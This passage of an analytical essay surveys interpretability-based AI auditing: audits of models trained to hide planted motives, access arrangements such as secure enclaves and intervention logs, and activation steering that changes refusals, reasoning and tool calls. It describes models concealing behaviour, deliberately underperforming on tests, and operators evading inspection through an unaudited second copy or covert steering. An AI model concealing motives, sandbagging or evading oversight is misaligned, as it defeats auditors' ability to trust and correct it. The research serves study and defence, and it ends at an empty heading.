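Testing a tool on a single planted motive may make it look better or worse than it is, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with 14 different hidden behaviours, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests and opposition to AI regulation. They trained the models not to confess. An investigating agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 talked to each model and then submitted ten guesses. It found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs using ordinary chat alone.

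The best tools used a second model to write many varied prompts, and did not use activations. Success rose to 58.0% when the target continued raw text outside the chat format, 53.2% when it wrote the user's next message instead of its own reply, and 51.6% when the agent supplied the opening words of the target's answer.

Tools that read or changed activations helped mainly with the models that were easiest to audit, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with stronger training against confession, they lowered the rate by about 3.5 percentage points, partly because they produced false leads. For instance, steering a model towards honesty often made it report faults it didn't have.

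Some individual results were much better. The agent found opposition to AI regulation in one of 16 runs by chatting, but in 14 with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It found the opposition in 15 runs with two of the prompt-based tools.

These numbers weaken the case for giving auditors internal access, but they don't show that a public chat window is enough. Users of a public chat service usually can't write the opening words of the model's reply or remove the chat format. An outside auditor would need a less restricted interface from the developer, which is a smaller request than asking for the weights. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite another exercise in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. Models with narrowly planted behaviours may also be easier to audit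 than models whose unwanted behaviours developed gradually.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied behaviour that nobody had planted. One AI agent searched ordinary conversations for odd responses and edited the prompts to look for their causes. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in only one of 30. A second agent then read the original conversation and had to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour.

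Access to an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder (a tool that splits an activation into simpler, labelled features) didn't improve the second agent's predictions. This held for predictors from three companies, and an overnight attempt to optimise the use of the tools made no difference. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

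Karvonen and his three co-authors had good reason to hope for a better result than the one they reported, because he had led the work on activation oracles and they had helped to develop natural language autoencoders. Still, the experiment tests whether a tool helps to predict the effect of an edit, not whether it exposes a model's hidden motive. The experiment also didn't include the Jacobian lens.

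*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that the oracles also hallucinate and give vague answers. They may also base their answers on a reconstruction of the text around an activation, in which case the auditor could have read the text instead. Barez and colleagues conclude in their survey that current internal tools give auditing agents no clear gain, and they treat the problem as open.

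### False confidence and the survey's position on dual use

An auditor who trusts a weak tool can be worse off than one with no tool. Barez and colleagues suggest that false confidence may be the most insidious risk of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of the field that tries to work out a network's internal mechanisms. They imagine a team that examines 30% of a model's computations and reports that it found no mechanism for deception. Such a mechanism could still be in the other 70%. They want such reports to state how much of the model the team examined and to rest on behavioural tests as well.

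Even careful work can turn out to be incomplete. One group of researchers explained how small networks learn a type of algebra. A second group argued that the explanation was incomplete and offered another, and a third showed that both had missed something.

The survey sorts the risks of the field into four kinds:

| Risk | What goes wrong | Expected |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | Partial or mistaken analysis makes a model look safer than it is | Now |
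| Operational | A tool that worked in testing fails silently in use | Near term |
| Adversarial | Attackers turn the methods against the model | Now |
| Opportunity cost | Interpretability takes resources from other safeguards | Long term |

False confidence and silent failure mostly harm the overseer. The table has no entry for operators who use a working tool against their own users.

Barez and colleagues call the techniques "inherently dual-use". A published account of how a model refuses dangerous requests can help an attacker write requests that don't trigger the refusal. Methods that rewrite a fact stored in the weights can insert a falsehood as easily as they correct an error, and such tampering will be harder to notice as the methods become more precise.

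Barez and colleagues nevertheless deny that this justifies restricting the research. They argue that better knowledge of complex systems has often strengthened both attack and defence, and that open publication lets independent researchers repeat the work and find failures that would otherwise stay hidden. They would manage the danger through the way people deploy and evaluate the methods.

This is a reasonable defence of open research, but it doesn't establish that the tools favour oversight. A discovery that strengthens both sides equally doesn't improve the overseer's relative position. The survey also recommends that researchers who find a failure in a deployed model work with the developer on a fix before publishing the details. This is sensible when criminals might exploit the failure, but it gives the developer advance warning when the developer's own conduct is the problem.

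### Amodei's case for urgency

In his essay, Amodei instead considers what happens if interpretability fails. Developers set the conditions under which a model learns but don't design what it learns, so a model might acquire a tendency to deceive that nobody intended. Talking to the model is a poor way to detect this, and Amodei compares it to asking people whether they are terrorists. He wants something like a medical scan that would reveal a wide range of problems, including lying, power-seeking and weaknesses that jailbreaks exploit.

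He describes a race between this work and the growing power of the models. In 2025 he thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, while a reliable scan might take five to ten years. By then Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but he suspected that even a small model might contain a billion concepts. The company aimed for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. The audit results published in 2026 show that much work remains to meet that goal, with little time left.

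To gain time, Amodei recommended more research, controls on chip exports to China, and rules that make companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability. The disclosure rules would let outsiders compare what companies say about their tests, but not read any activations. He considered it too early for the law to require interpretability scans.

The essay also shows how closely a developer's work connects reading a model with changing it. Amodei recalls "Golden Gate Claude", a version of the model in which Anthropic turned up the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge until the model mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations. In his medical comparison, the developer acts as the doctor, who scans the patient, prescribes a treatment and scans again.

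Ball and Hackemann would probably reply that Amodei is worried about the wrong danger. He worries mainly about models that act against their makers' intentions, while they worry about makers whose intentions are bad. Someone who thinks disobedient models are the much larger danger has good reason to develop the tools quickly and accept some misuse, but someone who mainly fears the makers has less reason to hurry, unless outsiders will also get to use the tools.

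### Whether to publish the methods

In 2023, some people in AI safety argued that researchers should withhold certain interpretability results. They feared that a better understanding of neural networks would help companies build more powerful models faster than it would help anyone make them safe.

*Interpretability Externalities Case Study* examines the H3 paper, which proposed a new model design that handles long texts with less computation than attention needs. The H3 authors credited an Anthropic paper on induction heads, the parts of a model that continue patterns from earlier in the text. The case study's author expected the design to have little effect on the pace of AI. According to a comment on the case study, H3 was nevertheless one of the reasons for a longer post, *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*. That post found no general answer and proposed weighing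 how much each result advances alignment against how much it advances capabilities.

The worry that interpretability research makes models more powerful has some basis. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay on a Stanford website, credits the study of attention with numerous fundamental improvements to models. The essay presents this as proof that interpretability is useful, but the people who wanted to withhold results would see it as a drawback. One commenter on the 2023 post doubts that interpretability is especially likely to make models more powerful. The commenter says that researchers should withhold a particular result if they strongly suspect it will do so, but that this applies to research of any kind.

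Some participants in these discussions did mention the danger from operators, pointing out that anyone who can steer a model towards a set of values could also use it to mass-produce slanted news or make it leave out neutral information.

Secrecy is a poor defence against that. Anthropic developed both the Jacobian lens and the natural language autoencoder, and also runs the models. If it had kept the methods to itself, it could still have used them however it liked, while outsiders could not have tested its claims. Sharing results only with trusted groups has the same drawback if most of those groups are developers. Anthropic instead released its training code and finished autoencoders for several open models. Karvonen and colleagues also ran their discouraging test on open models, and released their code and data so others can check the result.

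Publication also helps operators who could not have invented the methods, such as a ministry that runs an open-weight model and has no research team. Publication helps outside overseers less than the argument for openness suggests, because they still need Anthropic's permission to use the code on Claude.

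## The view that the two uses can be kept apart

When Anthropic lets an outside auditor run a lens on Claude, their agreement can specify what the auditor sees, what the auditor may change, and who keeps a record of both. People who think that oversight and control can be kept apart rely on terms like these. They can grant that a probe works for anyone who has it, whatever their purpose, and still hold that rules on access, records and duties can be designed to serve oversight.

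Accounting already separates oversight from control: a company's auditor can read the ledger but cannot move the money. The company's finance department can do both, however, just as an AI operator can both inspect a model and change it.

There are four main ways to try to keep the two uses apart: share readings without the means to change anything, divide custody of the tools, record every intervention, or show the readings to users.

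### Why auditors ask for internal access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues for giving auditors access to a model's internals. At the time, voluntary outside audits of leading models had mainly relied on inputs and outputs. A model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so auditors have to guess which ones matter, and they tend to miss backdoors and other rare failures. A developer who knows the tests can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault. Auditors who see only outputs also can't study a model separately from its filters, so they can't tell whether a refusal came from the model or a filter.

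With internal access, an auditor can compute how the output responds to small changes in the input and use this to search for inputs that make the model fail. The auditor can also retrain a copy to see whether a suppressed ability comes back, or read the model's activations. To illustrate the use of activations, Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that may tell conservatives and liberals what each wants to hear. Sample conversations could reveal this behavior but could hardly rule it out. If no classifier could predict the user's professed politics from the activations, that would be better evidence that the model doesn't adjust to them. The disappointing audits that Sheshadri and colleagues reported in 2026 weaken the case for reading activations more than the case for retraining.

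*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats output-only access as the minimum that auditors need, and warns that overly broad access could harm a company's competitive position or help attackers. It also says that queries have the advantage of testing the system as it behaves in practice. The weights a developer shows an auditor may not be the ones it deploys.

### Readings without the means to change anything

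Casper and colleagues propose three safeguards against leaks. The first is an interface that lets auditors run their own analyses while the weights stay on the developer's servers. In one version, auditors develop their tests on a mock model and then submit them to run on the real one. The second is access in a secure room at the developer's premises, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections of nuclear facilities. The third is a set of legal duties borrowed from financial auditing, such as confidentiality clauses and rules against conflicts of interest.

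These proposals would let auditors change a model as well as read it. A read-only interface would give them less access. For example, a regulator could send 10,000 invented loan applications to a bank's model and, for each one, get back the verdict and a score for "this applicant is an immigrant", taken just before the verdict. The regulator could compare the scores with the verdicts, but it would receive no weights or directions and could not add anything to the activations.

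Withholding the weights may not be enough to protect them. Casper and colleagues warn that an auditor could reconstruct the weights from some intermediate results, such as the product of weights and activations. They want developers to be able to object to a particular request and have the objection adjudicated. Experiments are needed to determine whether a recipient could also use plain readings to develop a way of changing the model.

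A read-only interface restricts the auditor, but it restricts an operator only if the operator rents the model from someone else. Stanley, in *Anthropic's Activation Oracles*, expects developers to run internal monitors themselves and offer business customers risk scores or alerts. He asks how customers can trust a monitor they cannot check. These customers could not steer the model, but they could still use the scores to decide which of its outputs to allow.

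*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outside access to frontier models still depends on the developer's discretion and that access to internals is highly limited. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes three levels of access and suggests the highest, which includes the internals, for cases such as a sudden jump in capabilities or a deployment decision that depends on the evaluation results.

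Security is one reason for the caution. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-supported report for the British defence think tank RUSI, lists seven risks of giving outside evaluators access, including model theft and stolen credentials. The list doesn't cover what a developer might do with its own access.

### Divided custody

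An auditor who submits a probe through the developer's interface may reveal it to the developer, who could then train the model until the probe stops firing. Under divided custody, the auditor keeps the probes and thresholds secret, the operator keeps the weights secret, and the probes run on the model inside a machine that neither party can inspect.

Such machines exist in the form of secure enclaves, or trusted execution environments, which are protected parts of a processor that encrypt their memory so that even the computer's owner cannot read what runs there. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) recommends enclaves for this purpose because they can hide the model from a regulator and the tests from the operator, which makes the tests harder to game.

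Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe what they believe is the first use of an enclave to protect one organisation's frontier-class weights and another's closed benchmark from each other. It works as follows:

1. One party rents and starts the enclave. Its only special privilege is that it can switch the enclave off.
2. The chip signs a fingerprint of the software inside. Each party compares this with the fingerprint of the software it expects, and uploads nothing if they differ.
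3. Both parties upload their secrets. Code runs only if both approve it. Either party can black out parts of its code, as long as those parts use only operations from an agreed list, none of which can send data out.
4. The enclave sends overall scores to the evaluator and shuts down.

The model was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. One run used a private safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, and another used tests from Singapore's AI safety institute. This was a considerable advance on the 2024 trial described in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, which OpenMined, the nonprofit behind the software, ran with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. That trial used GPT-2, a small open model from 2019, and five rows of a biology dataset. NIST, the American standards agency, also plans to use OpenMined's software in its evaluation research.

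The secrecy depends, however, on the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer not colluding. Google supplied both the model and the cloud in this pilot, so the evaluators were relying on the chip makers not to help Google. Half of the paper's 30 authors work at Google.

The pilot hid prompts, not probes. Hiding probes looks possible but takes an extra step, because a probe's direction comes from the model's own activations, which the auditor doesn't have. The auditor could send two secret sets of prompts into the enclave, compute a direction $v$ from them there, and take out a single number:

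$$\text{alarm rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\langle h_i, v\rangle > \tau\big]$$

Here $h_i$ is the activation on test case $i$, $\tau$ is the auditor's threshold, and the bracket equals 1 when the score exceeds $\tau$ and 0 otherwise. The operator would not learn which concept the auditor was looking for, and the auditor would never have a direction that could steer the model.

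### Records of every intervention

A third arrangement lets the operator intervene but requires it to keep a record. Each time the operator's software steered the model or a gate fired, the software would log the time, the rule that applied, the strength of the change, who approved the rule and the stated reason. An overseer would hold a copy that the operator could not edit. Users would see a notice when a rule, such as one on weapon recipes, had changed their answer, but the rule's exact threshold could stay confidential.

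Records would supply some of the evidence about motives missing from the cases Ball and Hackemann discuss. A log of changes to Grok's instructions would show whether the employee who altered its answers on South Africa had a superior's approval. The reason given for the change might be false, but a named person would have given it.

The overseer's actions need a record too, because an inspector who can read activations could also look up what a model has inferred about particular users. Stanley describes what he calls "activation escrow", in which investigators query a model's internals inside a secure enclave and the queries can be audited. He also advises customers to ask developers for enough saved material to reproduce an incident. But he is concerned with unreliable models and attackers, and an honest operator has little reason to falsify the log.

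### Giving the reading to the user

Operators could also show the readings to users. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that showed users the model's estimates of their age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, and let them change those estimates. The chatbot ran on LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open Meta model that is now several generations old.

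The researchers had no suitable real conversations with users whose traits were known, so they generated 13,900 conversations in which language models played users with assigned traits. To infer a trait, they added an unfinished sentence in the chatbot's voice, such as "I think the gender of this user is", and ran a linear probe on the activation at its last token. The best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time on synthetic conversations held back from training.

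To change the model's guess about a user, the researchers trained a second set of probes on the activations at the end of the user's message, then steered the model with these probes' directions while it wrote its answer. They tested this on 30 questions for each trait and used GPT-4 to judge the answers. The answers shifted as intended in 93% to 100% of cases, compared with 80% to 93% when they steered with the directions from the reading probes. In one example, the chatbot first offered both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii. After the researchers set the user's status to low, it claimed that there were no direct flights. An operator could make the same change without showing the user a dashboard, and the user would have no reason to suspect it.

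Nineteen people tried the system, most of them students or researchers. They asked for advice on an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan, using a plain chat window, one with the display, and one with both the display and the controls. After six turns, the guesses about age, gender and education were right 78% of the time. Across all turns, they were right more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%).

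Many participants used the controls to find out what the chatbot would tell other people, and nearly half of them found biased answers. One who had asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives was given eight days after he set his status to low. Three got more detailed answers when they set their gender to male. A woman asked the chatbot, "why didn't you recommend hiking when I said I was a girl?" Five participants were uncomfortable seeing the guesses and seven worried about privacy, but participants overall rated their wish to see the guesses at an average of 6.1 out of 7.

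These results are a problem for read-only arrangements. The display showed people what the model had inferred about them, but they often had to change the inference to find out what difference it made. A user or auditor who can only view the inference may miss this kind of bias.

The most direct successors left out the controls and displayed the model's traits instead of the user's. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) gave people designing a chatbot a forecast of its personality, computed from activations. Although participants had misjudged 11 of the 15 traits the researchers could analyse, the forecast didn't change how they revised their designs. It did increase their trust.

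In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, the same researchers (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026) then tested a live display with 246 participants. The display showed six traits, including toxicity and sycophancy, and updated them after each message from the user. Participants who saw either this display or a static version judged the chatbot more accurately than those who saw none, by about a third of a standard deviation. Those who saw the live version were more accurate than those who saw the static one, by a similar margin. People without a display became more confident in their ability to predict the chatbot, though their judgements were no better.

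But "accurately" here means in agreement with the activation scores. One participant ignored the display, read replies that seemed supportive and gave the chatbot the highest rating for empathy. The researchers treat this as a large error because the empathy score was negative on every turn. They had checked that their scores rose and fell with how strongly the chatbot was instructed to show a trait. Still, the participant may have been right about the replies. If people trust a display over their own reading of the text, a dishonest operator could also easily use it to mislead them.

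### The second copy

All four arrangements face the same objection. Because the operator hosts the model, it can keep one copy for inspection, with the agreed interface, log and display, and serve the public from another copy with the same weights and added steering code. The second copy needs little extra hardware, since the operator has to run a model for the public anyway.

Read-only access still limits auditors and business customers, who don't host the model, but it never limited the host. An auditor's findings about the weights are also still partly useful, because a motive trained into the weights will be present in every copy that uses them. But inspecting one copy may not reveal steering that the operator applies to another.

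Divided custody is the most defensible way to separate the two uses. Running a second copy of the model doesn't reveal the auditor's probes, so the operator still cannot tailor its model to them. But the operator can build its own probes, and the enclave certifies only what ran inside it. Divided custody therefore protects the audit but doesn't prevent the operator from using interpretability tools itself.

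Records are not a sufficient safeguard on their own, because use of the second copy is not logged. They may still deter some operators. If a company certifies that its log is complete, a leaked file or a former employee can prove the certification false, which matters if the law punishes such false statements.

The user's display also fails if the operator produces it, because the operator can show readings from the clean copy. A user who presses a button and sees the answer change learns that the button works, but not whether something else is also steering the model. Users can trust the display only when they run an open-weight model themselves, which makes them the operator.

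Records and displays would be much stronger if users could check that their answers came from the inspected system. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running audits inside enclaves and publishing signed results in a public registry, so users can verify that they are dealing with the audited model. Its prototype ran typical benchmarks on Llama-3.1, an open model. For a commercial service, the operator would also have to agree to serve the public from verifiable hardware. Ball and Hackemann suggest that a certificate of verified alignment could be a competitive advantage, but Casper and colleagues expect developers to limit auditors' access unless the law requires them to grant it.

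## Does reading a decision give the power to change it?

Suppose a user asks a company's bookkeeping assistant how to record a payment. Just before the answer begins, the model's activation scores 3 on direction A, which is associated with "fraud", and 0.5 on direction B, which is associated with "lawful entry". The later layers follow the higher score, so the model is about to suggest a false invoice.

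The company can stop this with a gate that has a threshold of 2 on A. Because 3 is more than 2, the software withholds the answer and sends a refusal. The company can also exchange the two scores. If the directions have length 1 and stand at right angles to each other, the exchange is

$$h' = h + (0.5-3)\,v_A + (3-0.5)\,v_B$$

The new activation scores 0.5 on A and 3 on B, and the model suggests a lawful entry.

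Suppose instead that A corresponds to "criticism of the company" and B to "praise", and the user asks whether the company's product is safe. With the same scores, threshold and formula, the gate now withholds a warning, and the exchange turns the warning into praise. An inspector who read the activation after the exchange would find a score of 0.5 on A, too low to trip the gate.

### Reading and withholding

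The gate in this example leaves the activations alone, yet with it the company already controls what the user gets.

Even a mediocre probe will do. Suppose that 30% of a model's draft answers to some question are critical of the company, and that the operator discards every draft the probe flags and draws another. The probe catches 90% of the critical drafts and wrongly flags 5% of the others. Critical drafts that slip through then make up 3% of all drafts, and other drafts that pass make up 66.5%, so the critical share of what users receive is

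$$\frac{0.03}{0.03+0.665} \approx 4.3\%$$

Users would see criticism in about 4% of answers instead of 30%, and the operator would need to generate only about 1.4 drafts per answer. Every sentence users read would still come from the unaltered model.

Redrawing the answer works only with readings taken while the model writes, because the activation at the last token of the prompt is the same on every draw. A gate that acts before the first word can therefore only block the answer or send a prepared text. No gate can make the model write a tailored answer that it never gives on its own.

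An operator can intercept a model's outputs, so a reading gives the operator a means of control even if the direction it was read from plays no part in the model's computation. Changing the answer from inside the model is harder, because the direction has to affect what the later layers do.

### Exchanging concepts with the Jacobian lens

Real directions overlap, so a score on one includes some of the other. To exchange two concepts cleanly, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* first works out how much of each direction the activation contains:

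$$c = V^{\dagger}h, \qquad h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big)$$

The columns of the matrix $V$ are the two directions, and its pseudoinverse $V^{\dagger}$ gives the two amounts $c$. The function $\sigma$ swaps these amounts, and everything outside the two directions stays the same.

In the sport test, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the lens directions for "Soccer" and "Rugby" at every token, and Sonnet 4.5 then named rugby as the sport it had thought of. Asking the model what it had in mind would therefore not have revealed the edit.

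Naming a word is an easy case because the lens is built from the effect of activations on words. Cases where the model uses a concept but never outputs it are harder. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers 8. When the researchers replaced the concept "spider" with "ant", it answered 6. In the rhyming verse, they replaced the planned word "fight" with "light", which also changed the word before it, so "coming fight" became "morning light".

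In one example closer to a decision, the prompt listed earlier choices between A and B, ending in A, and told the model whether the last outcome had made it happy or sad. The model should repeat its choice if happy and switch if sad. The lens showed words such as "repeat" or "switch" before the model answered with a single letter. When the researchers swapped these plans between the happy and sad prompts, the choice flipped in both directions. They did not try this on a loan verdict, but the operation would be the same.

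In a larger test on 50 factual prompts that require an unstated intermediate step, the exchange put the matching new answer first in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Gurnee and colleagues also checked whether the vector for "spider" contained some of the answer "8". If it did, exchanging "spider" and exchanging "8" should take effect at the same depth, but exchanging the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier.

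They then tried one edit on many questions. If the model reads "France" from a common store, replacing it with "China" should change the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent, and in the example they show, it did. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the edit worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled its strength. It failed mostly where the lens had registered the original concept weakly, as it did with number words. Countries registered strongly and were easy to exchange. The strength of a reading was therefore a fair guide to whether the edit would work, and could help someone choose where to intervene.

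The lens also led to a method for permanently changing a model. Gurnee and colleagues reasoned that a model thinks partly in terms of what it might say later, so they trained one to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved in conversations with no interruption, and removing the new lens directions from its activations undid most of the improvement. A developer with different principles could presumably train those in the same way.

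### Refusals and skipped reasoning

Hannah Cyberey and David Evans of the University of Virginia studied censorship in *Steering the CensorShip*. They looked for a direction that would both measure how strongly a model tended to refuse and let them set the strength of that tendency. They worked with eight small open models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Yi families.

Their method differs a little from subtracting the average over one set of prompts from the average over another. They scored each prompt between −1 and 1, according to how likely the model's next few words were to contain phrases of compliance or refusal. They weighted the activations by these scores, so prompts with a clear outcome counted for more. The reading for a new prompt is its position along the resulting unit vector, measured from the average $\bar{h}_0$ of prompts with no clear outcome:

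$$\text{reading} = (h - \bar{h}_0)\cdot \hat{v}$$

This reading correlated reasonably well with how the models responded. To change the response, Cyberey and Evans moved each activation to the neutral point and then along the same vector. They tested steering towards refusal on 300 harmless instructions and used another model to estimate the probability that each response was a refusal. Without steering, the average probability was between 1% and 3%. With steering at full strength, it was 93% or more in six models, 69% in Yi-1.5-6B and 47% in Llama 2 7B. Steering can also remove refusals, including those that developers add for safety.

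A censor would have to make refusals depend on the topic, because a model that refuses nearly everything is no use to them. But Cyberey and Evans describe a more ordinary commercial use, in which a vendor could use the same technique to adjust refusals for different customers, with more for underage users and fewer for businesses under contract. They call the technique "agnostic to the purpose of the censorship", and argue for publishing such work so that companies and governments aren't the only ones who have it.

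The second half of their paper concerns models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They examined three models of 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters that had been distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning that a developer trained these smaller models on its outputs. They gave each model 1,455 prompts on subjects the Chinese Communist Party was likely to find objectionable. The smallest model skipped its reasoning on 60% of these and the other two on 75%. No model skipped it on more than about 5% of harmful or harmless prompts.

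The models skipped the reasoning on 33% to 44% of the sensitive prompts without using a refusal phrase. Their answers often followed the government's position. This is closer to manipulation than a refusal is, because a user who gets a full answer has less reason to look elsewhere. The percentages probably overstate how often this happens with political questions in general, since one of the two prompt sets consisted of questions chosen because an earlier Qwen model had refused them.

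Cyberey and Evans also found a direction for skipped reasoning, this time in the 7-billion-parameter model. Its reading tracked the behaviour more closely than the refusal direction's had, perhaps because a single token at the start of the reasoning determines whether the model skips it. Moving activations up the direction made the model more likely to skip its reasoning, and moving them down made it less likely. An auditor could use the direction to find which topics trigger the suppression, and an operator could use it to suppress reasoning on demand.

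### Redirecting an agent's actions

Language models increasingly work as agents that call tools, which are external functions for tasks such as sending a message, looking up a price or issuing a refund. Altering an agent's output can therefore change what action it takes, as well as mislead the user. In *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice of tool can be read from the model's activations before it writes the call.

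Their recipe needs no training. For each tool they took two or three requests that should lead to it and averaged the activations at the last token of the prompt. This average is the tool vector. To read a new request, they found the tool vector closest to its activation. To redirect it from tool $a$ to tool $b$, they added part of the difference between the two vectors:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,(\bar{h}_b - \bar{h}_a)$$

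The edit changed the activations once, at the last token of the prompt, and the model wrote the rest normally. The main test used eight open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters and 15 invented tools, which gives 210 ordered pairs of tools. With $\alpha$ at 0.7, the edit switched the call to the target tool in 56% to 78% of pairs, depending on the model. Without the edit, the models chose that tool in at most 1% of pairs. Random vectors of the same length switched the call in at most three of the 210 pairs.

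Some models also gave the new tool inputs in the form it required. When asked about the weather in Tokyo and steered towards a search tool, Gemma 3 4B searched for "weather in Tokyo". When asked to translate "hello" and steered towards a music tool, the model made the less sensible choice of requesting a song called "hello". Supplying the new tool's name without steering had a similar effect, so the model may only have been adapting to the name.

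The edit worked less often on real software interfaces. The eight models switched in 47% to 77% of pairs on a set of airline tools and in 10% to 77% on a set of retail tools. On ToolBench, a benchmark of real interfaces from several fields, the edit usually moved the call to the right field but reached the right tool in only 23% to 37% of pairs. It never switched a call between "send_email" and "send_message", whose vectors are nearly parallel. An operator might therefore struggle to replace an action with a close, less noticeable substitute, although the edit still switched most calls on another set of similar tools.

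Part of the failure occurs because an edit at the last layer changes only the first token the model writes. If two tool names both begin with "get", the edit can't switch the model from one to the other. The edit could therefore work on only 165 of the 210 pairs, and in each of the three best models it switched at least 161 of those.

The edit may only make the first word of the tool's name more likely, without affecting any decision. To check, Wu and colleagues built another direction that only raises the name's score, and compared it with the difference between tool vectors at different depths in three models. The name direction did at least as well at the last layer, but the difference between tool vectors switched more calls in the middle layers. After the researchers removed the parts of that difference that pointed towards the tools' names, it kept 92% to 100% of its switches at the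 best middle layer but was almost useless at the last layer. Some of the choice is therefore already present, and can be changed, well before the model prepares a word.

The vectors can also help flag likely errors, because a model is more likely to pick the wrong tool when a request is about equally close to two tool vectors. On four models, the difference in closeness predicted wrong calls with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.78, where 0.5 is chance. This is a modest result, based on only 13 to 61 errors per model. Wu and colleagues note in their ethics statement that an operator with access to the activations could redirect important calls without any sign in the response, and that an evaluator could use the same access to study how the model selects a tool.

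### A detector and an editor in one system

*TRACE* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2026) combines detection, editing and record-keeping in a safeguard for chatbots. The system learns a codebook of 800 recurring activation patterns, called concepts, and assigns each token's activation to the nearest concept as the model writes. Each concept has a harmfulness score based on how often it appeared in training responses labelled harmful.

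A small network reads the sequence of concepts and estimates a risk $q_i$ for each token. The running risk after $t$ tokens is

$$R_t = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{t}(1-q_i)$$

The cumulative risk can only rise. If every token carries a risk of 0.1, it passes 0.5 at the seventh token, and an operator could stop the answer there. The system edits activations separately, whether or not the cumulative risk has passed 0.5. Whenever an activation falls under a harmful concept, the system turns it towards the nearest benign concept, by an amount that grows with the harmfulness score.

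Garg and colleagues tested the system on three open models of about 8 billion parameters, using two sets of safety prompts. On the prompts that had originally led to harmful responses, the edits reduced the attack success rate from 63–87% to 6–59%. Refusals on safe prompts changed by at most 1.2 percentage points. Adding a single refusal direction throughout stopped every attack but also made the models refuse at least 92% of the safe prompts. Part of the improvement may come from worse text, because in three of the six settings the edited responses missed one of the quality limits the researchers had set.

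A safeguard should not affect ordinary users, and the system did very well at this. A censor would value the same quality, because a change that affects only the targeted answers is hard to notice. Whoever labels the training responses decides what the system treats as harmful. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that editing activations could serve harmful purposes.

For every edit, the system also records the concept it found and the concept it moved towards, which would help an overseer. After training, a second language model names the concepts from examples. In the one codebook the researchers examined this way, the names were consistent for 422 of the 796 concepts common enough to test. The system edited 283 of the 284 harmful responses in the test set, but only 79 contained an edit from a concept with an agreed harmful label to one with an agreed benign label, so an inspector could read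 the purpose of the edits directly in little more than a quarter of the cases. Even in those cases, as Garg and colleagues point out, a name doesn't prove that the concept caused anything.

A log of alarms would leave out much of this activity. The system edited about 11% of the tokens in safe responses on average, but its detector raised a false alarm on fewer than 5% of those responses.

### Readings that give no lever

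In all these cases the researchers found a direction that worked for both reading and changing the decision, but a direction that reads a decision well doesn't always change it. If the activation in the toy example were (3, 0.5, 3), with the third number a leftover copy of the first, a probe on the third number would predict fraud perfectly. Setting that number to zero would change nothing, because the later layers use only the first two.

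Statisticians write the difference as

$$P\big(y \mid s\big) \quad\text{and}\quad P\big(y \mid \mathrm{do}(s)\big)$$

A probe estimates the probability of behaviour $y$ among cases where the score happens to be $s$, but steering depends on the probability of $y$ when somebody sets the score to $s$ without changing the input.

Gurnee and colleagues tested passages in Spanish and other languages. The lens showed the name of the language equally well in every task, but this gave the researchers control over only some of the tasks. When they replaced "Spanish" with "French", the model reported that the passage was in French. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the text in fluent Spanish and noticed an inserted French sentence. The pattern held across eight passages.

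Sometimes the lens doesn't show information that the model has. To continue a text with lines of a fixed width, a model must track the length of each line. No numbers appeared in the lens while the model wrote such lines, and swapping the forties for the sixties didn't move the line break. When the researchers asked for the line's length, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. An operator who relied on these edits would therefore have more power over what a model reports and reasons about than over what it does automatically.

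In a further experiment, Gurnee and colleagues trained ordinary probes to read the unstated step in 90 factual prompts, then split each probe into a part made of lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for 10% to 15% of the probe's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials. Swapping the much larger remainder did so in 28%, and in 6% once the researchers stopped it from acting through the lens directions. Most of what such a probe reads therefore has little effect on the answer. This supports the hope that readings are harmless, but it also shows which part of a probe an operator could use to change answers.

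### Predicting a call or a cheat

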